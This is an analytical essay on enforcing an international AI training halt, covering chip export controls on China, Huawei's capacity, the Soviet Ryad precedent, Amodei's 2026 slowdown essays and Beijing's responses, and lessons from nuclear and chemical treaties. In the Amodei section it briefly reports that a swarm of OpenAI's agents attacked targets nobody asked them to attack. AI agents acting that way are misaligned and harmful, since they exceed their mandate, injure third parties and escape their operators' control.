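Chip scarcity probably changed what Chinese researchers worked on more than it increased what they achieved. That change could still undermine a halt, because a limit on training compute, such as the one in MIRI's draft, becomes weaker as methods improve. If denying chips to a holdout pushes its researchers towards efficiency, and they publish their methods as DeepSeek has done, everyone can train better models with the same compute, including anyone hiding a small cluster inside a member state.

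### The dispute between Huang and Anthropic

Jensen Huang argues that tighter controls would only speed up China's progress towards self-reliance, and that Washington would do better to keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. In the autumn of 2025 he said that China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* partly supports him, finding that the controls limit China's access to advanced technology in the short term but are unintentionally making its push for independence more unified and urgent.

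Anthropic takes the opposite view in *2028* (2026). It sees little evidence that China's efforts will challenge American and allied leadership in chips, and notes, as FDD does, that China's large chip programmes began years before the controls. Anthropic thinks the United States might gain a 12-to-24-month lead in frontier AI if Washington closed the loopholes and stopped distillation. McGuire also wants to keep the controls, arguing that Huawei's weakness shows they work.

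Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia loses Chinese customers when Washington restricts its chips, and Anthropic competes with Chinese labs, which would be weaker rivals with less compute. McGuire has no such commercial interest, but he worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, whose administration wrote the broad controls. Anthropic's figures for Huawei's output, 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027, are the same as those in McGuire's aggressive case, so the two analyses are not separate pieces of evidence.

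The two sides are partly answering different questions. Huang is talking mainly about China's effort, while Anthropic and McGuire are talking about its capability. There is good evidence that the effort has risen. UDN reported that Ding Xuexiang, who leads the technology drive, told large AI companies that anyone who refused to use domestic chips was a traitor. On capability, the figures for chip output and compute so far support Anthropic and McGuire.

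They disagree mainly over whether selling more chips to China would slow its own chip industry. Huang's policy works only if Chinese buyers choose Nvidia and Beijing lets them, and in 2026 Beijing mostly did not. Anthropic cites an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who was eager for American chips and dismissed the worry that importing them would slow self-sufficiency. If he is right, sales would add to China's compute without slowing its effort to make its own chips. But he was speaking as a buyer, and Beijing's refusal of the H200 suggests that Chinese officials think imports do slow domestic suppliers.

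Anthropic's goal of a one- or two-year American lead would fall well short of what a halt coalition needs. Anthropic believes talks with China on AI safety are most promising while the United States is far ahead, but Beijing could just as easily see a campaign to preserve that lead as containment and become less willing to sign any agreement.

Some of this should become clearer in 2027, when Huawei will have to expand without its old stock of foreign memory and its customers will have less access to rented Nvidia chips. If Huawei's output still nearly doubles, as it did in 2026, Epoch's forecasts are probably too low and Huang's warning will look stronger. If output stalls while Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to argue that the controls have sped up China's AI programme.

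## Whether excluded states form a rival technology bloc

States that lose access to American technology could replace it together by sharing suppliers, standards and systems, forming a technology bloc separate from the countries that excluded them. Such a bloc would concern a halt coalition if the excluded states could together train models that none of them could train alone. The nearest precedent is the Soviet bloc's attempt to build computers jointly.

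### The Soviet bloc's shared computers

From 1949 the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on which goods to withhold from communist countries, with computers near the top of the list. Christian and Petrov (2025) argue in *Assisting an Automatic Dream* that the embargoes, along with Moscow's wish for its own economic space, helped prompt it to create Comecon, the economic organisation of the communist states. CoCom itself is unlikely to have been a cause, because Comecon began in January 1949, before CoCom existed, although Washington had started restricting exports to the bloc the year before.

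The shared computer programme came almost two decades later, after Western controls had loosened. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello, 2010), a history of the embargo in the 1960s, describes how Washington began to license simple computer production lines in Eastern Europe, and how IBM sold machines to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary. Within months, in December 1967, the Soviet leadership ordered a large computer programme that would use Western technology, and moved resources away from the country's own designs. The leadership expected its allies to buy what Western governments would not sell to Moscow. In 1969 Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the Soviet Union in building a common family of machines, called Ryad, which copied the design of IBM's System/360.

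IBM began producing the System/360 in 1964–65, and the Soviet bloc's first Ryad machines went into production in 1972. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) put the bloc about seven years behind the West in the mid-1970s. It predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using machines comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of roughly fifteen years. This was an adversary's forecast, but an academic survey, *The Soviet Bloc's United System of Computers* (1978), also called Ryad backward by Western and Japanese standards, though important to the bloc. The Soviet Union also made far fewer computers. According to Cappiello, it made 5,800 between 1966 and 1970, while IBM was installing more than 1,200 System/360s a month in 1967, enough to match those five years of Soviet output in less than five months.

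Historians blame both the embargo and the Soviet system for the lag. Cappiello thinks policies on both sides widened it. Secrecy cut military engineers off from civilian ones, technical schools taught no computing until 1969, and broken machines could wait years for repair. Galeev and Sastry, in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, stress how badly the Soviet Union distributed the computers that got through the embargo. A truck factory, a military plant, the state tourism agency and the Olympic committee might all be trying to get the same IBM machine. Results also varied within the bloc, although every member faced CoCom's export controls. East Germany's ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, the CIA found, while Hungarian engineers could not get an IBM program to work on the Soviet ES-1020. Better engineering could evidently make up for some of the embargo's effects.

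Copying added a delay, because Ryad's designers could not start until IBM had finished. The CIA expected their designs to become more like IBM's and the delay to grow. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister who had opposed the 1967 decision, later said that of two possible paths "we chose the wrong one". Nobody can know whether the other path, domestic research, would have done better. The CIA thought copying a proven design had removed many of the risks and in some cases saved time.

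Bulgaria did gain from the arrangement. It was over 80% rural when the communists took power, and by the mid-1980s it held more than 45% of the electronics export trade within the bloc, according to Christian and Petrov. It specialised in processors and memory devices, which its allies bought. But that share compares it only with other communist producers. Bulgaria also relied on a licence from the Japanese firm Fujitsu, industrial espionage and United Nations projects staffed partly by Western experts, so its rise is weak evidence of what an isolated bloc could do.

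The Soviet Union could also press its allies to take part, since it kept troops in several of their countries and sold them cheap raw materials. China has no such hold over Russia or Iran.

### What Russia and Iran buy from China

American officials said in April 2024 that about 90% of the microelectronics Russia imported the previous year had come from China. A good part of that trade was probably in Western goods, a pattern Egorov and colleagues found in Russia's extra imports from friendly countries. The 90% figure therefore does not by itself show that Russia and China formed a technology bloc. China was partly a supplier and partly a route round the embargo, as Eastern Europe had been for Moscow.

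Cooperation on AI itself is harder to document. On 1 January 2025 President Putin instructed his government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank behind Russia's GigaChat models, to work more closely with China on AI. Sberbank told Reuters the next month that it planned joint research with Chinese scientists. Both were statements of intent, and neither mentioned supplying chips.

In Iran's case, the best-documented sales involve telecoms and surveillance equipment. ZTE admitted in 2017 that it had illegally shipped American-made equipment to Iran, and Washington banned the company in 2018 after it breached the resulting settlement. ZTE almost collapsed, which gave other Chinese firms a strong reason to be careful. Chinese exports to Russia similarly fell in the spring of 2024 after Washington threatened to punish foreign banks that financed Russia's war industry. China's largest companies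 sell far more to the rest of the world than to either country.

The American rule of November 2026 sets the same limit on renting American chips for companies based in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 other countries, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A Russian company that wants to rent a large amount of compute will therefore have few legal choices outside China, whether or not the two governments trust each other.

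Two studies together suggest that sanctions could move a country's trade towards China and that its United Nations votes would follow. Jamal Ibrahim Haidar's *Sanctions and Export Deflection* (2017) estimated from Iranian customs records that exporters redirected about two-thirds of the non-oil exports that sanctions blocked in 2008 to countries that had not imposed any. Gustavo Flores-Macías and Sarah Kreps (2013) found that African and Latin American countries that traded more with China between 1992 and 2006 tended to side with it more in United Nations votes. But neither study tests both steps on the same countries, and governments under Western sanctions often disagreed with the West long before they were sanctioned.

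### Few chips to export

A bloc that wanted to train frontier models would need a supplier of AI chips, and the only candidate is China, chiefly Huawei. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the US Bureau of Industry and Security told Congress that he expected most or all of Huawei's AI chips to go to companies inside China. Bloomberg reported the next month that Huawei had offered chips, in the low thousands at most, to possible buyers in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had not closed a deal.

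Huawei makes up for weak chips by using many of them. Geopolitical Monitor, an analysis site, reports that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which joins 384 Ascend processors into one machine, outperforms Nvidia's comparable system but does much less work per unit of electricity. CloudMatrix might suit a buyer with cheap power and no access to Nvidia. But the 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 would fill about 3,900 such systems, and Chinese companies want nearly all of them.

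Huawei has little computing power to share with other countries. If it exported a tenth of what it is expected to produce in 2026, all its foreign customers together would get the equivalent of about 88,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A single data-centre project can be almost that large. The Internet Governance Project, a Georgia Tech research group critical of the controls, cites a Reuters report that by March 2026 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, was working with a Malaysian cloud company on a project with about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. That equals 60,000 to 80,000 H100s, by Geopolitical Monitor's comparison of the two chips.

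China's purchases are also evidence against a closed bloc. The Internet Governance Project reports that China's imports of chipmaking equipment reached a record $51.1 billion, almost five times the level of a decade earlier. Over those ten years the American share fell from 23% to 9%. Denied American tools, China bought the extra equipment mainly from Japan, the Netherlands and Singapore, which are American allies or partners. Russia and Iran do not make such machines. They could buy from China, but in 2025 their combined GDP was only about a seventh of China's.

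### States restricted without being rivals

The American AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have sorted countries into three tiers. About 18 close partners kept almost free access to American AI chips, and China, Russia and similar states remained barred. Most other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and Israel, fell into a middle tier with national limits. Poland objected, and the European Commission complained that the rule treated EU members differently from one another. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before most of it took effect. Governments had only four months to respond and spent them lobbying, so we cannot tell whether they would have turned to Chinese suppliers.

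The United Arab Emirates had longer to choose, because it had needed licences for the best American chips since October 2023. Its leading AI company, G42, removed Huawei equipment and gave up its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. In May 2025 Washington and Abu Dhabi reached a preliminary understanding that could let the Emirates import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. This is close to conditional pressure, since the Emirates gained American access in exchange for cutting ties with China, and it drew the country away from Beijing. That access was valuable because Huawei had nothing comparable to offer. But under the rule of November 2026, advanced chips for the Emirates need licences again unless the transaction involves only approved companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The same rule disrupts Israeli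 chip designers, who cannot qualify for one of its two categories of trusted firm.

Malaysia tried to hedge in May 2025, when a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Huawei Ascend processors. The deputy minister withdrew the statement a day later, after it drew attention in Washington. Earlier that month, BIS had warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere could breach American export controls.

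When the November 2026 rule required licences for chip exports to Malaysia and four other countries, the Malaysian government mostly complied. "We will comply," its second finance minister said in The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The trade minister told Malaysian journalists in Shenzhen that anyone who wants American chips has to follow American rules, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Malaysia also told data centres not to serve seven companies that Washington had just blacklisted over suspected smuggling.

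Complying was fairly cheap for Malaysia. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule exempts chips going to American-owned companies if the exporter reports the sale, and Malaysian ministers say Western firms own most of the country's largest cloud data centres. CIMB, a Malaysian bank, estimated that the rule would reduce economic growth in 2027 by 0.19 percentage points at worst. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that the United States was also Malaysia's largest foreign investor in the first nine months of 2026, with about 60 billion ringgit against China's 38 billion. Defying the rule could be expensive, because it allows Washington to restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion.

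Malaysia has kept some independence, as its planned disclosure law will require data centres to declare only the processors that fall under American controls (The Straits Times, *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, 2026). The evidence is also only weeks old. It won't be clear how many Chinese tenants leave until the grace period for data centres that already serve Chinese companies ends in about mid-February 2027.

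States that comply can still become less willing to rely on Washington. Chatham House argues that unpredictable American policy gives even friendly states reason to diversify, preferably among countries like themselves, because American and Chinese companies own most AI infrastructure. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that Washington can add countries to the licensing list, so governments not on it also have some reason to hedge. A coalition enforcing a halt could lose the support of such states even if none of them joined China.

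Depending on Beijing carries similar risks. A country that built its data centres on Huawei chips would be exposed to the kind of pressure that China's minerals ban put on Washington. Even Russia, which has the fewest alternatives, is wary. In June 2025 The New York Times published an internal document in which Russia's security service described Chinese spying as a serious threat.

### Models spread more easily than chips

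Excluded states cannot increase their total number of chips by passing them to one another, since each chip Huawei sends abroad is one fewer for a Chinese lab. But any number of countries can copy a trained model without its developer losing anything. China's open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are therefore the most plausible way for a group of chip-poor states to become more capable together.

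Chinese open models have already spread well beyond any bloc. Jin and colleagues find that American and Chinese researchers work with them at broadly similar rates, and that Chinese developers also make heavy use of American models. The Chinese models rarely appear in American patents, perhaps because companies avoid disclosing their use. Excluded states benefit too. Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, said in February 2025 that it had used Alibaba's open Qwen model as a starting point for one of its own, which saved it part of the cost of training from scratch.

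Beijing promotes this as a policy. At a conference in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, provisionally based in Shanghai, and at the same conference a year later Xi called for open-source development and sharing. Supporting such an organisation is much easier for a government than changing suppliers. A state could join it and keep buying Nvidia's chips, so membership would be poor evidence that a technology bloc was forming.

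If the United States and China both agreed to a halt, the holdouts would have no major supplier of chips or new models. If China stayed outside, it could keep releasing models for the other holdouts to use. Jin and colleagues find that outside developers' best adaptations of an open model repeatedly match or beat the official release, with the largest gains among small models. MIRI's draft limits such further training for its members, but a holdout that had downloaded a strong model before the halt could keep improving it with whatever chips it had.

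## Whether universal safety rules provoke less backlash than containment

Malaysia and the Emirates accepted American chip rules that restrict other countries' AI but not America's. China, which has more means to resist, calls the same rules coercion. A halt coalition might meet less resistance if it also enforced its safety rule on its own members, because a state that lost its chips for breaking a common rule would have less reason to think the enforcers only wanted to keep it weak. No coalition has tried this with AI, so the evidence comes from a proposal that mixed a safety slowdown with chip denial, from arms treaties, and from a few experiments.

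### Amodei's essay and Beijing's replies

Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, that companies must slow the pace at which they improve AI models, without halting training. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly building their successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

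In the same essay, Amodei urged Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips" or chipmaking machines to China. He also called for action against smugglers and against Chinese use of foreign data centres over the internet, according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) quotes his view that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" of American companies over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If American companies slowed by more than that, he thought, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could dominate democracies militarily.

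In this plan, denying China chips gives American companies time to slow down. If they are seven months ahead, they can slow down by up to seven months without falling behind, and if denial widens the lead to 13 months, they can slow down by up to 13. From Beijing's point of view, though, American companies would become more careful only as China fell further behind.

Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance and that all parties should work together, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The state-run newspaper Global Times was blunter and called the essay a "Cold War playbook". It wrote that Amodei wanted to shut China out of global AI governance, and that doing so would raise the risk of losing control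 of AI, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out in the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

Stan also reports that the Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof of America's pursuit of technological hegemony in AI, but that quotation is probably about something else. On 9 September, three days before the essay appeared, the ministry used almost the same words about American claims that Chinese companies were distilling American models, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*. In Sinocism's translation of that statement, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory*, the ministry accuses Washington of wanting a world in which "only the US can win". Beijing was already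 suspicious when Amodei made his proposal.

### Why the essay does not test a universal rule

Amodei asked for a slowdown and for denial together, so Beijing's hostility could be a response to either. He did not offer to end the denial if China accepted the same limits. He had also wanted chip controls well before he wanted a slowdown. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post from early 2025, he defended them as a way to keep democratic countries ahead in AI. Chinese officials therefore had little reason to see the controls as enforcing a safety rule. A fair test would compare Beijing's response with its response to a slowdown proposed without denial, or with denial that ended once China joined.

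There are signs that Beijing would not reject a safety rule as such. ABC News notes that Xi has called for a global framework for AI governance, and that Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, has urged faster work on a system for managing AI security risks. Chen's ministry also reportedly helps Chinese companies smuggle chips, so the same official can be interested in AI safety and determined to get around restrictions on chips. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described Beijing's difficulty by asking, if Washington wants China's cooperation on safety while restricting its access to compute, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

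In a later essay of 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He called pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build it first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he again asked Washington to block chips and chipmaking equipment and to cut off remote access from China.

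Only the first of Amodei's three objections to a pause would disappear if China paused too. On his blog thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and suspects he would not. If Mowshowitz is right, the best-known American advocate of slowing down is not proposing a universal halt, and Beijing's replies to him are little evidence of how it would receive one.

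### The US-China AI dialogue

Xi visited the United States less than two weeks after the September essay. On 25 September the American government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Beijing agreed to all this while the chip controls were in force, so denying China chips does not rule out talks about AI, though neither side has to give anything up to take part in an incident-reporting channel.

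The chip dispute soon overtook the dialogue. On 16 November, in the same week as Trump's meeting with Xi in Shenzhen, Washington issued its rule on renting chips abroad. Guo said the next day that such restrictions "run counter to the common understandings reached by the two sides", Xinhua reported. On 30 November Washington warned American companies about the risks of doing business in China, hours after Beijing put export controls on some advanced robots, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk warning, says curbs hurt firms*. China's Commerce Ministry responded on 1 December with a list of grievances, including that Washington had restricted remote access to computing power "in an attempt to suppress China's artificial intelligence development", in the words of Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

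At the start of December, WPXI's *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms* reported three meetings between the leaders that year, agreements on trade and other issues, and another meeting expected in Miami later that month. Neither government had announced a limit on its own AI development. Ten weeks is too short to judge the dialogue, but so far it has given no sign that talks about a shared danger make denial easier to accept.

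### India and the unequal treaty

Nuclear treaties provide a longer record. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. That date included China, which had tested in 1964, but not India. The five recognised states promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament but set no deadline. The other members promised never to acquire the weapons and had to accept international inspection.

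India helped to shape the early negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1965 the UN General Assembly asked for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear states. India thought the final treaty failed that standard and never joined. Its foreign minister Jaswant Singh later called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid".

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 looked more equal, because it forbids every member to carry out any nuclear explosion. India's first prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, had called for an end to testing in 1954, and India co-sponsored the 1993 UN resolution in favour of a ban. Yet its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the UN that India would not sign "this unequal treaty, not now, nor later".

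India objected that the ban would affect countries unequally. The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests and could maintain its weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments. France and China had finished a last series of tests in 1996, shortly before the treaty opened for signature. India had exploded one device, in 1974. It also wanted the nuclear powers to commit to disarmament by a fixed date, which they refused to do.

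The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty can come into force only after 44 named states with nuclear reactors, including India, have ratified it. India called this requirement an attempt to coerce it and blocked the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva in August 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where 158 states voted in favour and only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against. India tested five nuclear devices in May 1998, and the treaty has still not come into force.

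### Inequality or security

The clause naming India probably did not cause its refusal, since Ghose had announced in June 1996 that India could not sign the treaty as it stood, before the negotiators settled the final list of 44 states. But it gave India a reason to obstruct the treaty instead of staying out. Under the clause, if the treaty was not in force by September 1999, the states that had ratified it could meet to discuss how to speed up its entry into force, and India could expect to be their main target. A government that wanted to keep the option of testing therefore had a reason to test before then, which resembles the incentive to hurry before pressure tightens.

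Security explains more of India's behaviour. In her June statement Ghose also said that countries around India were continuing their weapons programmes and that national security was a key factor in India's decision. After the 1998 tests, Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee wrote to President Clinton about a nuclear-armed neighbour that had attacked India in 1962 (China) and its help to Pakistan. India had already prepared a test in 1995, before the treaty's text existed. Party politics also mattered, because Vajpayee's Hindu nationalist party had promised to bring nuclear weapons into service and took office two months before the tests.

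India's conduct after its May 1998 nuclear tests is the best evidence on how much the test-ban treaty's inequality mattered to it. In September 1998 Vajpayee told the UN General Assembly that India was ready to conclude talks so that the treaty's entry into force would not be delayed beyond September 1999. The treaty was no more equal than before, but India now had test data and an open deterrent, so it had less to lose by signing. In the end India did not sign, and the US Senate's rejection of the treaty in October 1999 removed most of the pressure to do so.

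Argentina and Brazil followed a similar course without building a bomb. Both had long called the Non-Proliferation Treaty discriminatory. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear plants. Argentina joined the treaty in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty still had different rules for nuclear and non-nuclear states, but the two countries no longer feared each other.

One comparison does favour equal rules. In September 1996, India voted against the test ban but ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires every member to destroy its chemical weapons and accept inspection. India then declared a stockpile it had denied having and finished destroying it in 2009, years before Russia or the United States finished destroying theirs.

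| Treaty | Limits on the strongest states | Inspection | What joining brings | India's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Five states keep their weapons | Compulsory only for the others | Easier trade in civilian nuclear technology | Never joined |
| Test-ban treaty | Same ban for all, but some had already tested a great deal | The same for all, once in force | Little beyond the ban itself | Refused in 1996 |
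| Chemical Weapons Convention | Everyone destroys their stocks | The same for all | Continued trade in certain listed chemicals | Ratified in 1996 |

The comparison is imperfect because chemical weapons mattered much less to India's defence than nuclear ones, and because India and Pakistan had already agreed in 1992 to give them up. Equal terms probably made it easier for India to give up chemical weapons, but were not enough to make it give up nuclear weapons, which it thought it needed. A government that expects AI to decide military power will probably think it needs AI too.

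An AI halt could repeat the problem of the test ban. A limit of 10^24 FLOP, as in MIRI's draft, would be the same for everyone, but American companies have already trained many models above it. DeepSeek has too, so China's position would be closer to its own in the 1996 test ban negotiations than to India's. The states most likely to complain would be those that had not yet trained a large model, and they would have some grounds to.

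### Experiments on who applies the pressure and why

Sanctions experiments have mostly varied the sender or the reason given, and they give little support to the idea that a good explanation is enough to prevent backlash. Frye's question about Crimea showed that giving a reason can backfire if people approve of the conduct being condemned.

In *How Sanctions Affect Public Opinion in Target Countries* (2018), Guy Grossman, Devorah Manekin and Yotam Margalit studied Israel after the European Union decided in 2015 to label goods from settlements in the West Bank. The decision increased hostility to Europe and support for hardline policies. In a survey experiment that varied the type of sanction and the country imposing it, respondents were likely to favour concessions only under a comprehensive boycott by a key strategic ally. Who imposed the sanction mattered, apparently because Israel depends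 on that ally and not because the rule was universal.

In *Hostile Forces* (2022), a study of foreign pressure on China over human rights, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argues that criticism from a geopolitical rival tends to increase support for the government because people take it as an attack on the nation. If this carries over to AI, a rule that Brazil and Indonesia helped to enforce might provoke Chinese citizens less than the same rule enforced by Washington alone. Unlike human-rights criticism, however, a chip ban harms the public economically.

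Words can also affect public opinion in the state applying the pressure. In a reader's letter, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci cites research in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat, though he notes that the research covered the public and not political leaders. He thinks Amodei's case for export controls may be sound, but that leading with it gives up political room for manoeuvre to gain material leverage.

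Few studies have tested whether people in a target country react differently to the same sanctions when they come from the UN rather than a single state. Most available comparisons are observational. Navin Bapat and Clifton Morgan's *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (2009) found that, contrary to some earlier studies, sanctions by several states succeed more often than those by one. But Neuenkirch and Neumeier's estimates suggest that UN sanctions also reduce the target's growth more, so higher success need not mean that the target thinks them fairer. China can veto any Security Council sanctions against itself, so UN backing could only help with smaller countries that refuse to join a halt.

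A simple survey experiment could separate these effects. Researchers would tell four groups of Chinese respondents about a chip ban. One group would hear nothing more, and the others would hear either that the ban was for AI safety, that the United States had accepted the same limits, or that the ban would end if China joined the halt. To have an 80% chance of detecting a small but realistic difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups, the survey would need about 1,570 people per group, or about 6,300 in total.

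### Whether targets look past the stated reasons

Sceptics reply that governments judge pressure by its effects, and that losing access to chips does the same damage whether the motive is safety or supremacy. American officials have given national security reasons for the chip controls since 2022, and Guo answered in November that Washington "has repeatedly overstretched the concept of national security". Chinese officials can also read what supporters of the controls write for Americans. Anthropic states in its 2026 policy paper that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development", which is hard to reconcile with a rule meant to restrain everyone equally.

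The best support for the sceptics' argument comes from companies. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, Tao (2026) reports that Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, expects a long halt in shipments of Nvidia's H200 to speed up the shift to domestic chips as the performance gap narrows. His reasoning is about supply and performance, so it would hold whatever Washington's motive. A universal rule would therefore do little to prevent import substitution in a state that stayed outside it.

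Bauschard (2026) points out in *The Race to What?* that Americans may see a large US lead in AI as a safety cushion, while to China it "could look like a closing window". The lead can look threatening even alongside a statement of good intentions, which would not make it any smaller.

A state's decision to join an agreement depends on what will happen to it afterwards, which terms such as equal limits, inspections and relief change. This holds even if the sceptics are right, as they probably are, that speeches about safety do little to persuade states.

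### Terms that would make a universal rule believable

The earlier condition for compliance can be extended to include equal limits. A state that gives up its AI programme loses the programme's own benefits, which we can call A, and also loses ground to rivals that carry on, which we can call B. If the state thinks there is a probability r that the enforcers will really stop as well, its expected cost of complying is:

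C = A + (1 − r) × B

As before, the state gains from joining only if q × P exceeds C, where P is the harm from the pressure and q is the probability that the coalition lifts the pressure. Suppose A is 25, B is 15 and P is 50.

| Chance that the enforcers really stop | Cost of complying | Trust in relief needed to join |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 80% |
| 50% | 32.5 | 65% |
| 100% | 25 | 50% |

In this example, equal limits reduce how much the state must trust the coalition's promise of relief, though they don't halve the pressure or the temptation. They matter most to a state that mainly fears falling behind. If a government wants AI for its own sake, A is large and equal limits help much less, which fits India's refusal of the test ban.

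Salib and Goldstein (2026) apply much the same idea to Washington and Beijing in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They argue that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a mutual one. The threat raises P, and the mutual terms lower C. Amodei's version also raises P, but it hardly changes C because American companies remain free to keep their lead.

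The enforcers can make equal limits more believable by accepting them first. Anthropic has postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model from November to January, and plans to wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for AI research, according to InfoCom. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's delays are a real sacrifice, but they bind only one company, which can reverse them whenever it likes. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Washington could regulate on its own without losing its lead, partly because slower American releases would leave Chinese labs less to copy. If so, Washington would give up little by going first. Beijing might still be unimpressed by limits that left America in front, and Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI wins".

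Inspecting everyone would raise r further, because a rival cannot check a voluntary promise. In 1967, after industrial countries such as West Germany complained that only they would bear the burden of inspections, the United States offered to open its civilian nuclear plants to international inspectors. The offer helped to answer that complaint about commercial fairness, but it did not cover American weapons plants. The Chemical Weapons Convention went further in its text, but Congress gave the president power to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. MIRI's draft would put American and Chinese inspectors at each other's large training runs. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic could provide some practice, but they do not report to Beijing, and thezvi writes that the labs have not given them the full access they promised.

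Lifting restrictions on states that join raises q. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful model. Its members may not sell certain listed chemicals to states outside it, and the ban ends for any state that ratifies. An AI halt could treat chips the same way, with a published list of restrictions that are lifted automatically once inspectors confirm that a new member complies. American law is moving in the other direction. The AI Overwatch Act, one of three chip export bills that Amodei supports, according to thezvi, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips, at least in the version introduced in December 2025. If it passed, a president could promise Beijing relief and be unable to deliver it.
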